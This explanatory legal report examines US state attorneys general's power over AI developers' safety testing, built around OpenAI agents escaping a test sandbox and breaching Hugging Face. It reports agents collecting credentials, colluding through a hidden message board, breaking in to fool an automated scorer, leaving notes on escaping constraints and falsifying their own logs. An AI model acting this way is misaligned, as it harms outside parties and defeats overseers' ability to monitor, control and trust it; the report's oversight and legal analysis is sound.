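# State regulators' legal authority over frontier AI developers' safety testing and whistleblower protections

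## State attorneys general and their powers over companies

On 3 August 2026, fifteen US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, after AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) signed first, they asked OpenAI to stop a class of tests. Whether a state can tell an AI company how to test its models depends on what a state attorney general is and which laws the office can enforce.

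### The office, and how it differs from a regulator

An attorney general (AG) is a state's chief legal officer, who advises state agencies, represents the state in court and sues on its behalf. The National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do* also lists consumer protection as a typical duty, though duties vary by state. Voters elect the AG in 43 states, according to the government-relations firm MultiState, and the governor can dismiss the AG at will only in Alaska and Wyoming. An AG can therefore investigate an industry that the governor would prefer to leave alone. In many states, the AG also has authority under English common law tradition to sue in the public interest even where no statute specifically provides for it. A judge or jury decides the cases an AG brings.

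A company needs permission from a regulator, such as a licensing board or a drug agency, before it can start business or sell a product. The regulator can attach conditions, inspect the company and withdraw the permission later. An attorney general grants no permissions and normally acts on a suspicion that a company has broken the law or is about to. The two roles overlap because the attorney general is also the lawyer for the state's licensing boards, as the National Association of Attorneys General's *Civil Law* explains.

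A regulator's authority over a company sometimes prevents the AG from investigating it. In 2023 a Michigan appeals court held that the state's AG could not use the Michigan consumer protection act to subpoena the drug maker Eli Lilly about insulin prices. The act exempts conduct that a regulator's laws specifically authorize, and federal drug law authorized Eli Lilly to make and sell insulin. As of February 2024, the Michigan Supreme Court had agreed to hear an appeal, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. An AI developer would have trouble making the same argument, because no agency authorizes its models.

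That absence was a political choice. In 2023 OpenAI argued for licensing the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the most demanding state bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to prepare for the full shutdown of a model. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires certain developers of the largest models to publish how they manage risk and to report some safety incidents. Lawmakers wrote in the act that they meant "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend in part on developers' own care (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York followed in December 2025 with its RAISE Act, the second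 major law of this kind according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has since approved a third, which also requires outside evaluations.

None of the three laws requires companies to get an official's consent before releasing a model. Federal law does not require it either. CSIS reports that the executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to their models.

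### Why much testing happens out of sight

In safety testing, a developer checks what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. Much of this happens inside the company before release, when the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. Testers may also switch safeguards off, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests hides what the model can do. According to the August letter, which relies on public reporting, OpenAI's test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Both ran without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

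No customer has used an unreleased model, so none can complain about it, and no state inspector has a right to observe the tests. A state will usually learn of a test that went wrong from the company, an employee or whoever was harmed. In this case, the attorneys general wrote, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI had worked out that its own system was responsible. This is one reason the states, as well as employees, have an interest in the letter's demand that OpenAI protect employees who report concerns.

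### From letter to judgment

AGs tend to follow the same series of steps when they look into a company, although they can skip some, and most matters end before the last step.

| Step | What happens | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | The AG sets out concerns and makes requests | Nothing by itself, though it can warn a company to keep evidence |
| Investigative subpoena | The AG formally demands information before any lawsuit | Documents, written answers and sworn statements, if necessary with a court's help |
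| Complaint | The state files a lawsuit | A response in court; a change of conduct only if a judge grants a temporary order |
| Settlement or trial | The two sides agree on terms, or put their evidence to a judge or jury | In a settlement, what the company agreed to; at trial, testimony and evidence |
| Judgment | The court rules | Payments, and whatever changes of conduct the court orders |

Attorneys general often send companies letters, which take little effort. In August 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General sent the main AI companies a letter about chatbots and children on behalf of 44 attorneys general, and said it was not proposing any specific enforcement action.

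A subpoena is more serious. Most attorneys general can issue one before they sue, and many states call it a "civil investigative demand", according to *Consumer Protection* (Stempson 2018), a chapter of the attorneys general's own handbook. An ordinary plaintiff has to file a lawsuit before demanding a company's internal records, so the law-course text *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (Open Casebook) describes these demands as a tool that most civil litigants lack. Stempson adds that some attorneys general can also order a violator to "cease and desist", a phrase the August letter uses only as a request.

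OpenAI has already faced this second step more than once. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general had requested information from the company by June 2026 and that OpenAI said it was cooperating. Alabama went from a letter to a subpoena over the Hugging Face intrusion within three weeks, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

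A company that objects to a subpoena can challenge it in court, sometimes before any court has enforced it. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a New Jersey subpoena for a religious nonprofit's donor information had injured the organization even before a court enforced it. Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* explains that the subpoena caused this injury by deterring donors, whose freedom to associate is protected by the First Amendment. To sue that early, a developer that wanted to keep its test logs private would have to show a comparable injury, and it is not obvious that disclosing trade secrets would qualify.

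When a state sues a company, its complaint lists the remedies it wants from the court. Vermont sued Meta over Instagram's effects on teenagers and, according to the Vermont Superior Court's *Ruling on Motion to Dismiss*, asked for an order to change the company's conduct, civil penalties, the surrender of profits, and its costs. Such remedies can take years to obtain. Vermont sued in 2023, and in May 2026 Meta was still disputing whether the state's courts could hear the case.

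A state can ask for a temporary injunction, an order that binds the company while the case goes on, but it has to show why the order can't wait. Iowa asked for one to stop TikTok from making certain claims about its app's content and age ratings. The trial judge let the lawsuit proceed but refused the injunction because the state had not shown irreparable harm, according to the Iowa Supreme Court's *State of Iowa ex rel. Attorney General Brenna Bird vs. TikTok, Inc* (2026). A state that wanted a court to halt a kind of AI test would probably have to show irreparable harm too. The August letter asserts that OpenAI's products may pose an imminent risk of such harm, but proving that to a judge would be much harder than asserting it in a letter.

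An allegation is a claim that no court or other body with authority over it has yet decided. A finding is a conclusion on fact or law that such a body reaches after hearing evidence. The two are easy to confuse in news of early rulings. When judges decide whether a case may go forward, they generally assume that the state's version of the facts is true, as the Iowa Supreme Court did with TikTok, so a company can lose at that stage without anyone having established that it did anything wrong. Some cases do reach a verdict. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties after the state's AG sued it, accusing it of misleading users about safety (Claims Journal, *US Supreme Court Denies Meta's Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, 2026).

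### Three sources of power

State attorneys general draw their oldest and broadest power over companies from general law on business conduct. Every state and the District of Columbia authorizes its attorney general to enforce a statute against "unfair or deceptive" practices. The wording differs, but the tests in Vermont's claims against Meta are fairly representative. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material misrepresentation likely to deceive a reasonable consumer. It can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

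Consumer protection statutes have the strength of covering businesses of all kinds, including AI companies, but a state relying on one has to show how a safety test affected consumers. It could point to a false public statement about how carefully the company tests, or to residents harmed by a test whose effects spread beyond the test environment. The August letter named consumer protection and data privacy statutes as laws that OpenAI "may have violated", but did not specify the provisions or explain how OpenAI may have violated them.

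Statutes written for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, deal with safety directly, but they mostly require developers to disclose information. A California Legislature analysis described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" and as much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed. An attorney general enforcing such a law can check whether a developer published the required document and reported incidents as required, which is easier but less ambitious than judging whether a test was reasonable.

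The remaining source of authority is an agreement the company signs. An AG can settle with a company without filing a complaint, and the terms can go well beyond what any statute spells out. In 2013, Stempson writes, thirty attorneys general settled with Toyota over cars that accelerated without warning. The agreement barred Toyota from reselling vehicles with safety defects and required changes in how it monitored the safety of its certified used cars, in addition to restitution for consumers and $29 million for the states. Those terms come closer to directing a company's safety work than most statutes do. But the company has to agree, and it usually wants something in return, such as the end of an investigation or approval of a transaction. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI over the company's restructuring is one such agreement.

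### Companies based in another state

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and California was not among the fifteen states. Before a court in Iowa or Alabama can order the company to do anything, it needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over that particular defendant. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits this power. A company is normally "at home" in the state where it incorporated and the state where it has its main place of business, and courts there can hear any claim against it. For a court elsewhere to hear a claim, the company must have deliberately done business in the state, the claim must "arise out of or relate to" that business, and hearing the case there must be fair to the company.

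TikTok disputed both conditions in Iowa. It argued that its terms of service were a standard nationwide contract, that Iowans had chosen to download the app from other companies' stores, and that it had made the disputed statements about age ratings outside Iowa. The Iowa Supreme Court rejected these arguments in January 2026. Devices in Iowa had activated the app hundreds of thousands of times, and TikTok collected data from those users and sold advertising aimed at them. The claim related to that business because, by the state's account, the "12+" age rating persuaded Iowa parents to allow the download. TikTok also complained that it might have to defend itself in fifty states. *Iowa Supreme Court* (Laird, 2026) quotes the court's reply that doing business in many states is no defense.

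The Vermont Supreme Court reached the same result on similar facts in *State of Vermont v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2025). According to the complaint, more than 40,000 Vermont teenagers used Instagram each month, and Meta had studied them as a market. The court held that Vermont did not need to show that Meta had made its alleged misstatements in the state or aimed them at it. Iowa and 46 other states and commonwealths had filed a brief supporting Vermont, which suggests that attorneys general of both parties think this power is worth defending. The US Supreme Court turned down Meta's appeal in May 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. The question is not settled in every state. The North Carolina Supreme Court heard TikTok's version of the argument in September, according to News From The States' *NC Supreme Court weighs whether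 state can pursue TikTok lawsuit* (2026).

A website that people in a state can open may not be enough to give that state's courts jurisdiction over the company that runs it. Bloomberg Law's *Indiana Company Proves Jurisdiction Error by Iowa Federal Court* (2025) reports that registering to do business in Iowa is not enough there either. A large volume of business in a state does not by itself give its courts jurisdiction over unrelated claims. Both state courts discussed a 2017 case in which the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb had sold almost 187 million pills of one drug in California. The US Supreme Court still held that people from other states, who had neither bought the drug nor suffered harm from it in California, could not sue the company there.

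Companies can also dispute jurisdiction at the subpoena stage, but they can lose the objection if they don't raise it properly. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, a Massachusetts court ruled in 2023 that a supplier of protective gear had given up its objection because it answered the attorney general's demand with a letter of refusal and never filed a motion.

For OpenAI, the first condition looks easy for any state to meet, since ChatGPT has users everywhere who agree to its terms and provide data. The second is harder to meet when the complaint concerns an internal test of a model that no resident has used. A state would have a stronger argument if it claimed that OpenAI had misled residents about how safely it develops the products it sells them, which is close to what Iowa and Vermont argued, or that the intrusion itself harmed people in the state. The TikTok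 and Meta rulings all concerned products already available to the public, and it is still unclear how far their reasoning applies to an internal test.

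## The fifteen-state letter to OpenAI of August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents, which can carry out long series of actions without a person directing each step. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI less than two weeks later.

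### The intrusion and its discovery

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials, and copied some private code and data.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, with software that uses AI to separate real threats from routine security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an AI agent system had run from start to finish. The company had already reported the incident to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was behind it.

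The best-known figure from the incident also comes from Hugging Face, which found more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's log. In a later timeline, it counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, so the count seems to include steps they took elsewhere.

OpenAI was late to learn that its own agents were connected with the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misbehaving inside its research systems. Staff connected those agents with the attack on 20 July, after the two companies compared evidence. In its first public statement, OpenAI gave a more flattering impression by saying that its security team had discovered the activity "internally".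 That was true of the alert on 19 July, but by then the break-in had been over for six days and Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

### Who signed, and on what basis

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led the group. Her co-signers came from six southern states (Texas, Florida, Alabama, Arkansas, Oklahoma and South Carolina), four midwestern ones (Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska and Indiana), three western ones (Utah, Idaho and Montana) and Pennsylvania. (The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists Alaska in place of Arkansas, but Tim Griffin of Arkansas signed the letter.) All fifteen are Republicans. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that Republican attorneys general had also written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May with questions about the company's nonprofit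 status.

Bird described the incident more bluntly than the letter did. "The AI weaponized itself," she said in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and she accused OpenAI of playing down the breach.

The attorneys general relied only on news articles and on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, which probably explains why they named no statute and wrote only that OpenAI "may have violated" the law. A consumer protection or data privacy claim would need more facts than the letter contains. Most of what OpenAI describes the agents taking is credentials, code and test material, so a state with a data privacy claim would probably have to show that the material also included personal information about its residents.

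The attorneys general did not mention computer crime laws, although they alleged that OpenAI's model gained "unauthorized access to several computer networks". Such laws generally punish people who break into systems on purpose, and OpenAI says that nobody there intended what the agents did. California's SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report the incident, but none of the fifteen attorneys general can enforce that law.

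### Two requests and a demand

The attorneys general "ask" OpenAI to preserve evidence and to stop a class of tests, but "demand" that it protect employees who speak up.

**Preserving evidence.** The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories listed eleven categories of material for OpenAI to keep. Four cover the July intrusion, including how OpenAI learned of it, the unreleased model involved, and any internal review or public statement. Another four cover possible precedents: cases where models used login details they had found online, tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, earlier break-ins by OpenAI's models, and notes in which an agent explained how to escape the company's constraints. The other three cover OpenAI's safety policies for evaluations, any complaints or recommendations about safeguards, and the staff who know about any of these matters.

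The list covers a lot of material. It has no start date, and its category on safety policies includes "any evaluation of OpenAI models", even one unrelated to hacking. The category on complaints would include, for example, an employee's email asking for more human monitoring of a test.

The request is not legally binding by itself. The attorneys general warned that failing to keep the material "could result in spoliation sanctions if litigation were to ensue". Spoliation is the destruction or loss of evidence that someone had a duty to keep, and only a court could impose sanctions for it. That duty arises from the prospect of a lawsuit, and after 3 August OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not foreseen one.

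Before the letter arrived, OpenAI took two sensible security measures that could each have destroyed evidence on the attorneys general's list. In early July, its staff rebuilt a shared internal software store where agents had been leaving each other messages before the break-in. The staff wiped those messages during the rebuild, although OpenAI says that it preserved the old store's storage. After 20 July, they also began rebuilding the computers that the agents had compromised. The unreleased model still exists, and OpenAI says that it encrypted the model and restricted access to it.

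Keeping a document doesn't oblige OpenAI to hand it over. If a state later demands the records of the internal investigation, the company may argue that attorney-client privilege protects some of them. Outside lawyers took part in its response, assisted by experts including the security firm CrowdStrike.

On employee protection, the attorneys general switched to the verb "demand", telling OpenAI to ensure that no personnel "face any adverse action", such as dismissal, for "any protected whistleblowing activity" or for "reporting any unlawful or harmful activities by OpenAI". The stronger verb adds no legal force. The applicable whistleblower law already prohibits retaliation for protected activity. Which employees and reports are protected depends on the statute.

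The words "or harmful" probably go further than the law does, because many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who reported a dangerous test that broke no rule might not be covered, so the attorneys general were asking OpenAI to promise that protection, despite the verb they used. They did not accuse the company of punishing anyone, but they had a practical reason to raise the subject. Some of their most damaging statements came from unnamed people who had talked to Reuters, and some of those people may work at OpenAI.

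**Stopping the tests.** The attorneys general asked OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from internal evaluations that prompt its models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", a description they took from OpenAI's 21 July post. They cited no power to order this, so if OpenAI had refused, a state would have had to seek a court injunction.

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop only one kind of hacking test, "unless and until" the company shows that it can run such tests "in a controlled and responsible way". They did not explain who would judge this or by what standard. If the condition were binding, it would work rather like a license, with state officials deciding when a company may resume a test, but the attorneys general cited no law that gives them that role.

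It is reasonable to oppose stopping such tests for long, because a company that no longer measured its models' hacking skills could release a model without knowing what it could do. The attorneys general argue that this test did the kind of damage it was supposed to help prevent, and that it harmed outsiders. Both points seem partly right, and they are compatible if the company pauses the tests until it can contain them better.

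OpenAI had already paused the test. According to its August report, it began stopping ExploitGym soon after the alert on 19 July and then blocked it from running. It says there that it will restart work case by case, subject to its own restrictions and reviews. The company had therefore done much of what the attorneys general asked, but it kept control over when to resume.

### Where the letter's facts came from

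The letter combines statements from sources of very different quality into one continuous story. Some are OpenAI's own admissions, and others come from the Reuters article *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), which attributes them to people familiar with the investigation. The table sorts seven of the statements by their status on 3 August.

| Statement in the letter | Where it came from |
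|---|---|
| OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July |
| The agent carried out more than 17,000 "attacker actions" | Hugging Face's technical timeline, which it reconstructed from logs |
| OpenAI did not realize that its own products were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI | Reuters, from unnamed people; Hugging Face had confirmed that it told law enforcement |
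| An agent left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints | Reuters, from three unnamed people |
| In earlier tests, someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems | Reuters, from one unnamed person |
| The purpose of the intrusion was to steal an answer key | The attorneys general's summary of OpenAI's early explanation |
| OpenAI acted "without reasonable controls or oversight" | The attorneys general's own characterization |

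The first statement is the most reliable, because a company rarely admits something damaging about itself unless it is true. The attorneys general still stretched it a little by quoting a commentator who summed up OpenAI's wording as "no guardrails". Switching off the filters left another safeguard in place, the isolated environment, and that safeguard failed.

Hugging Face's count is also good evidence, because the company had the attacker's log. But Hugging Face was the victim and used AI models to analyze the log, so a court would want to know how it defined an "action".

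The letter treats the two statements about notes and monitoring with too little caution. Reuters reported that three people had described the notes but only one had described the disconnected monitoring. The attorneys general quoted both sentences without their attributions, so the claim with one source looks as well supported as the claim with three. They kept the attribution for another Reuters passage, in which four people said that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests.

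The attorneys general sometimes cited the press for facts that OpenAI had confirmed. For example, they cited a BBC article for the statement that the agent had used four logins to access four other services. OpenAI had published the same numbers on 28 July, with details that make the episode sound less alarming. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and they only read the contents of the other two.

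The last row of the table differs from the others because logs and witnesses alone cannot settle it. Whether OpenAI's controls were "reasonable" is a judgment about what a careful company would have done, and in a lawsuit a judge or jury would make it after hearing both sides. Whether the event was "misconduct", as the attorneys general call it, or an "incident", as OpenAI calls it, is also a matter of judgment.

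### How others described the letter

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve records, but several accounts made the letter sound more powerful than it was. *Attorneys general from 15 states order OpenAI to preserve every record* (2026), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, makes the clearest mistake by calling the request an order in both its headline and its text. *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), from the legal news service MLex, describes the attorneys general as "directing" the company to preserve materials. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* says they demanded preservation. Its headline also suggests that the states wanted to receive the records, but so far they had only asked OpenAI to keep them.

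The Pennsylvania attorney general's office made the same mistake as journalists when it announced that the coalition "demands" preservation. Its announcement also contains a more consequential error, stating that OpenAI "released" an experimental model that had never left the company as a product. A released product would have given the states a much easier case under consumer protection law.

Fox Business was more careful, presenting the letter's account of the incident as allegations and noting that the officials had "stopped short of announcing a lawsuit".

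Unlike the letter, the subpoena that the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued later in August is an order. It begins with the words "YOU ARE ORDERED TO APPEAR" and cites the section of the Alabama Code that gives the office the power to issue it.

### OpenAI's response and its later account

OpenAI did not publicly dispute the states' authority. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson told Business Insider that the incident was "an important moment for AI safety" and that the company took the officials' questions seriously. OpenAI promised to give the officials a technical report and to publish its findings. In the remarks The Next Web reported, the company made no commitment about the tests or about employees who report concerns.

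On 5 August, OpenAI staff revealed at the Black Hat security conference that the agents had broken into the company's own systems before they attacked anyone else, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The technical report came out on 26 August, along with OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the incident a "warning shot".

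Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They examined the agents' messages and reasoning on behalf of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of its models for their experiments. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their editing decisions. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so the two documents support each other only where they cover the same events.

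Together, these publications changed the story that the attorneys general had told on 3 August in several ways.

The attorneys general wrote about a single agent, "OpenAI's agent", but Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These were among roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The findings also change the picture of an agent leaving notes "for future versions of itself", because most of the messages the investigators describe went to other agents running at the same time.

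The account of the agents' motive also changed. In July OpenAI had explained that the models were after the test's solutions, and the attorneys general described this as an attempt to steal an answer key. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers days before they attacked Hugging Face. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI now agrees that most of the agents already had the answers, though it still lists looking for solutions online as one of the main causes. The correction does little to help OpenAI's defense, since the agents were cheating either way.

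The agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and some succeeded. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Even if OpenAI preserved every log, a state would still need an expert to determine which entries were reliable.

OpenAI's first post described the unreleased model as "pre-release", which suggests a product on its way to customers. On 28 July the company clarified that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, but the attorneys general still used the older term in their list of evidence a week later. According to the August report, the prototype was responsible for most of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, played a smaller part. A state that wanted to connect the incident to a consumer product would therefore have to focus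 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's report strengthened the states' position on one important point. The attorneys general had written that the company was "on notice of the risks", but in early August their evidence for this came mainly from unnamed sources. OpenAI has since confirmed a series of missed warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, the day before agents got back onto the internet.

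OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The company concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, as is a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar. He wrote that the incident was "far larger" than OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested, and that the company had not answered key questions from his letter of 10 August, which was not backed by a subpoena.

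No court has heard the evidence, so none of this amounts to a finding. But American courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it, so a state that sued would no longer need Reuters' sources to show that OpenAI's staff had seen warnings. It would still have to prove that ignoring them broke a particular law.

OpenAI has also begun to argue that it can test safely. It says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access, and using much more computing power to monitor the reasoning that models write out as they work. If the attorneys general asked it to show that its tests were "controlled and responsible", it would presumably cite these measures, though outsiders have no way to check most of them.

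Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the prompt, the written instructions it gave the agents for the test. The prompt could show whether anyone had told the agents to leave other companies' systems alone. It falls within the categories of evidence that the attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep, but a state that wants to read it will need a subpoena or OpenAI's cooperation.

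## Alabama's subpoena and Florida's lawsuit under consumer protection law

Alabama issued a subpoena for many of those records on 20 August 2026, seventeen days after the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. Florida had sued the company over ChatGPT in June, and in September it asked a court to restrict the development of new models. Both states rely mainly on general consumer protection law written long before anyone tested AI agents. It applies fairly well to a company's public claims about its testing but is poorly suited to the testing itself.

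### What Alabama asked for

The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), an order to produce documents, gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer sixteen requests. Many of the requests concern the July intrusion: who took part in the test, which systems the agents reached, what safety measures OpenAI had in place, and what losses anyone suffered. The state defined the intrusion to include any other unauthorized access by OpenAI's agents that month, so the requests also cover the break-in at OpenAI itself.

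Other requests have no time limit. Alabama wants documents about every incident in which an OpenAI model entered a system without permission and every current or past test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why. This requirement could apply to any of the agents' wiped messages that OpenAI cannot recover. Someone at the company must also swear that nobody has concealed or altered anything.

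The most sensitive request is for the identity of every employee, officer or agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* argues that this request and the August letter's demand for whistleblower protection "work together". That is partly true, because these people would be useful witnesses and OpenAI would take a legal risk if it punished someone whose name it had just given to a state. But the request also makes OpenAI compile a list of its internal critics, which could include people who spoke in confidence. The subpoena contains no promise to keep their names private.

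The Next Web also points out that no request mentions Alabama consumers or conduct directed at Alabama, which it sees as an obvious reason for OpenAI to object. That objection might not succeed at this stage, because courts usually give attorneys general a lot of room to investigate, since the point of an investigation is to find out whether anyone broke the law. OpenAI might do better by objecting to the breadth of requests for "all materials relating in any way" to a subject. The subpoena mentions no penalty for refusing, so Alabama would normally have to ask a court to enforce it.

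Alabama's subpoena did not ask about consumers, OpenAI's advertisements, or the number of its users in the state. A deception case compares what a company told the public with what it did. Alabama can find the advertisements itself, but only OpenAI has the evidence of what it did. The lack of information about consumers would matter more in a lawsuit, because Alabama would eventually need evidence about its own residents too.

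OpenAI had already received a subpoena from a larger group of states. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served it on 12 June for a coalition of 42 attorneys general. They wanted documents on advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, consumer and health data, and its treatment of children and older people. The subpoena came a month before the intrusion and focused on ChatGPT users, but it also covered deep-learning models and internal policies, so some of OpenAI's answers could concern testing.

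### Which practices each state prohibits

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced that the state was investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" had violated consumer protection law. This sounds more like an accusation of unfairness than of deception, but Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act has no general ban on unfair practices. It bans listed practices, such as misrepresenting the quality of goods, and any other "unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive" act in trade or commerce. A careless test is not false or misleading in itself. "Unconscionable" usually describes a grossly one-sided bargain with a customer, and Hugging Face had made no bargain with OpenAI about the test.

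Several other states have similar limits. The Texas attorney general can sue over "false, misleading, or deceptive" practices but has no general power over unfair ones, and Virginia's act also mainly covers deception. Kansas and Utah prohibit deceptive and unconscionable practices. New York's main statute covered only deception until early 2026, when a new law allowed its attorney general to also pursue unfair and abusive practices. Florida prohibits unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices, which gives it broader grounds to sue than Alabama or Texas, although all three signed the August letter.

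### Could the test support a deception claim?

A deception claim requires a material representation, made in trade or commerce, that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A representation is material if it could affect a consumer's decision. Leaving out important information can also be deceptive. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes a similar test from Florida case law that also requires the consumer to suffer some detriment. A state usually doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

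A state would do better to focus on what OpenAI has told the public about its testing than on the July test itself, which was not a representation to consumers. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the test, and the prototype responsible for most of the attack was never for sale. If OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet when the company told customers that it tests dangerous abilities in secure isolation, that statement could be deceptive even if the test harmed no consumer. The statement would be the violation, and the test records would be evidence that it was false. This theory also deals with the problem that the direct victim was a business.

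Such a statement could well be material, because people who give ChatGPT their private information or let it act on their computers have reason to care whether OpenAI can control its models.

OpenAI's best defense would be that its statements about safety are opinions or aspirations. Courts generally don't treat vague praise, or puffery, as a representation, because a reasonable buyer wouldn't rely on it. In its complaint, Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". That statement would be hard to prove false, since a company can care about safety and still run a bad test. A claim that every hacking test runs without internet access would be much easier to check.

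Published safety policies fall in between. They can describe tests in detail, but companies often write them as plans and reserve the right to change them. A plan can still mislead people if the company already knows it isn't following the plan. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A state could argue that the same reasoning should apply when a company tells consumers it believes its testing is careful, although securities cases do not bind courts that apply consumer law.

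A state could also allege that OpenAI deceived users by failing to disclose the warnings it received between May and July. This claim seems weaker because companies don't have to tell customers about every internal problem, and the state would have to explain why this one mattered to someone using ChatGPT at home. The state would have a much better case if it could identify a specific false claim about testing. Published test figures, for example, led to a Texas settlement with a healthcare AI company. California's SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty by prohibiting certain false statements about catastrophic risk.

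### Could it support an unfairness claim?

An unfairness claim does not depend on what the company told the public. Under the usual test, which Congress wrote into the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1994 and Vermont used against Meta, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A likely injury can be enough. Florida's complaint relies on this test and on an older, looser one, under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers.

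Injury is the hardest part for a state to prove. Hugging Face lost credentials and private code and had to investigate the attack and repair its systems, but it is not a consumer under Alabama's act, which defines one as a natural person who buys goods or services for personal, family or household use. Florida's definition includes businesses, but Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI when the agents attacked it. A state could look for residents whose data the agents took from Hugging Face, or argue that more tests like this one are likely to injure ordinary people. That argument would require a court to act on a prediction, and OpenAI would reply that it has paused the test and improved its controls.

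The state would have little trouble showing that the victims could not have avoided the harm. Hugging Face's users did not know about the test, and Hugging Face could only respond once the attack had begun.

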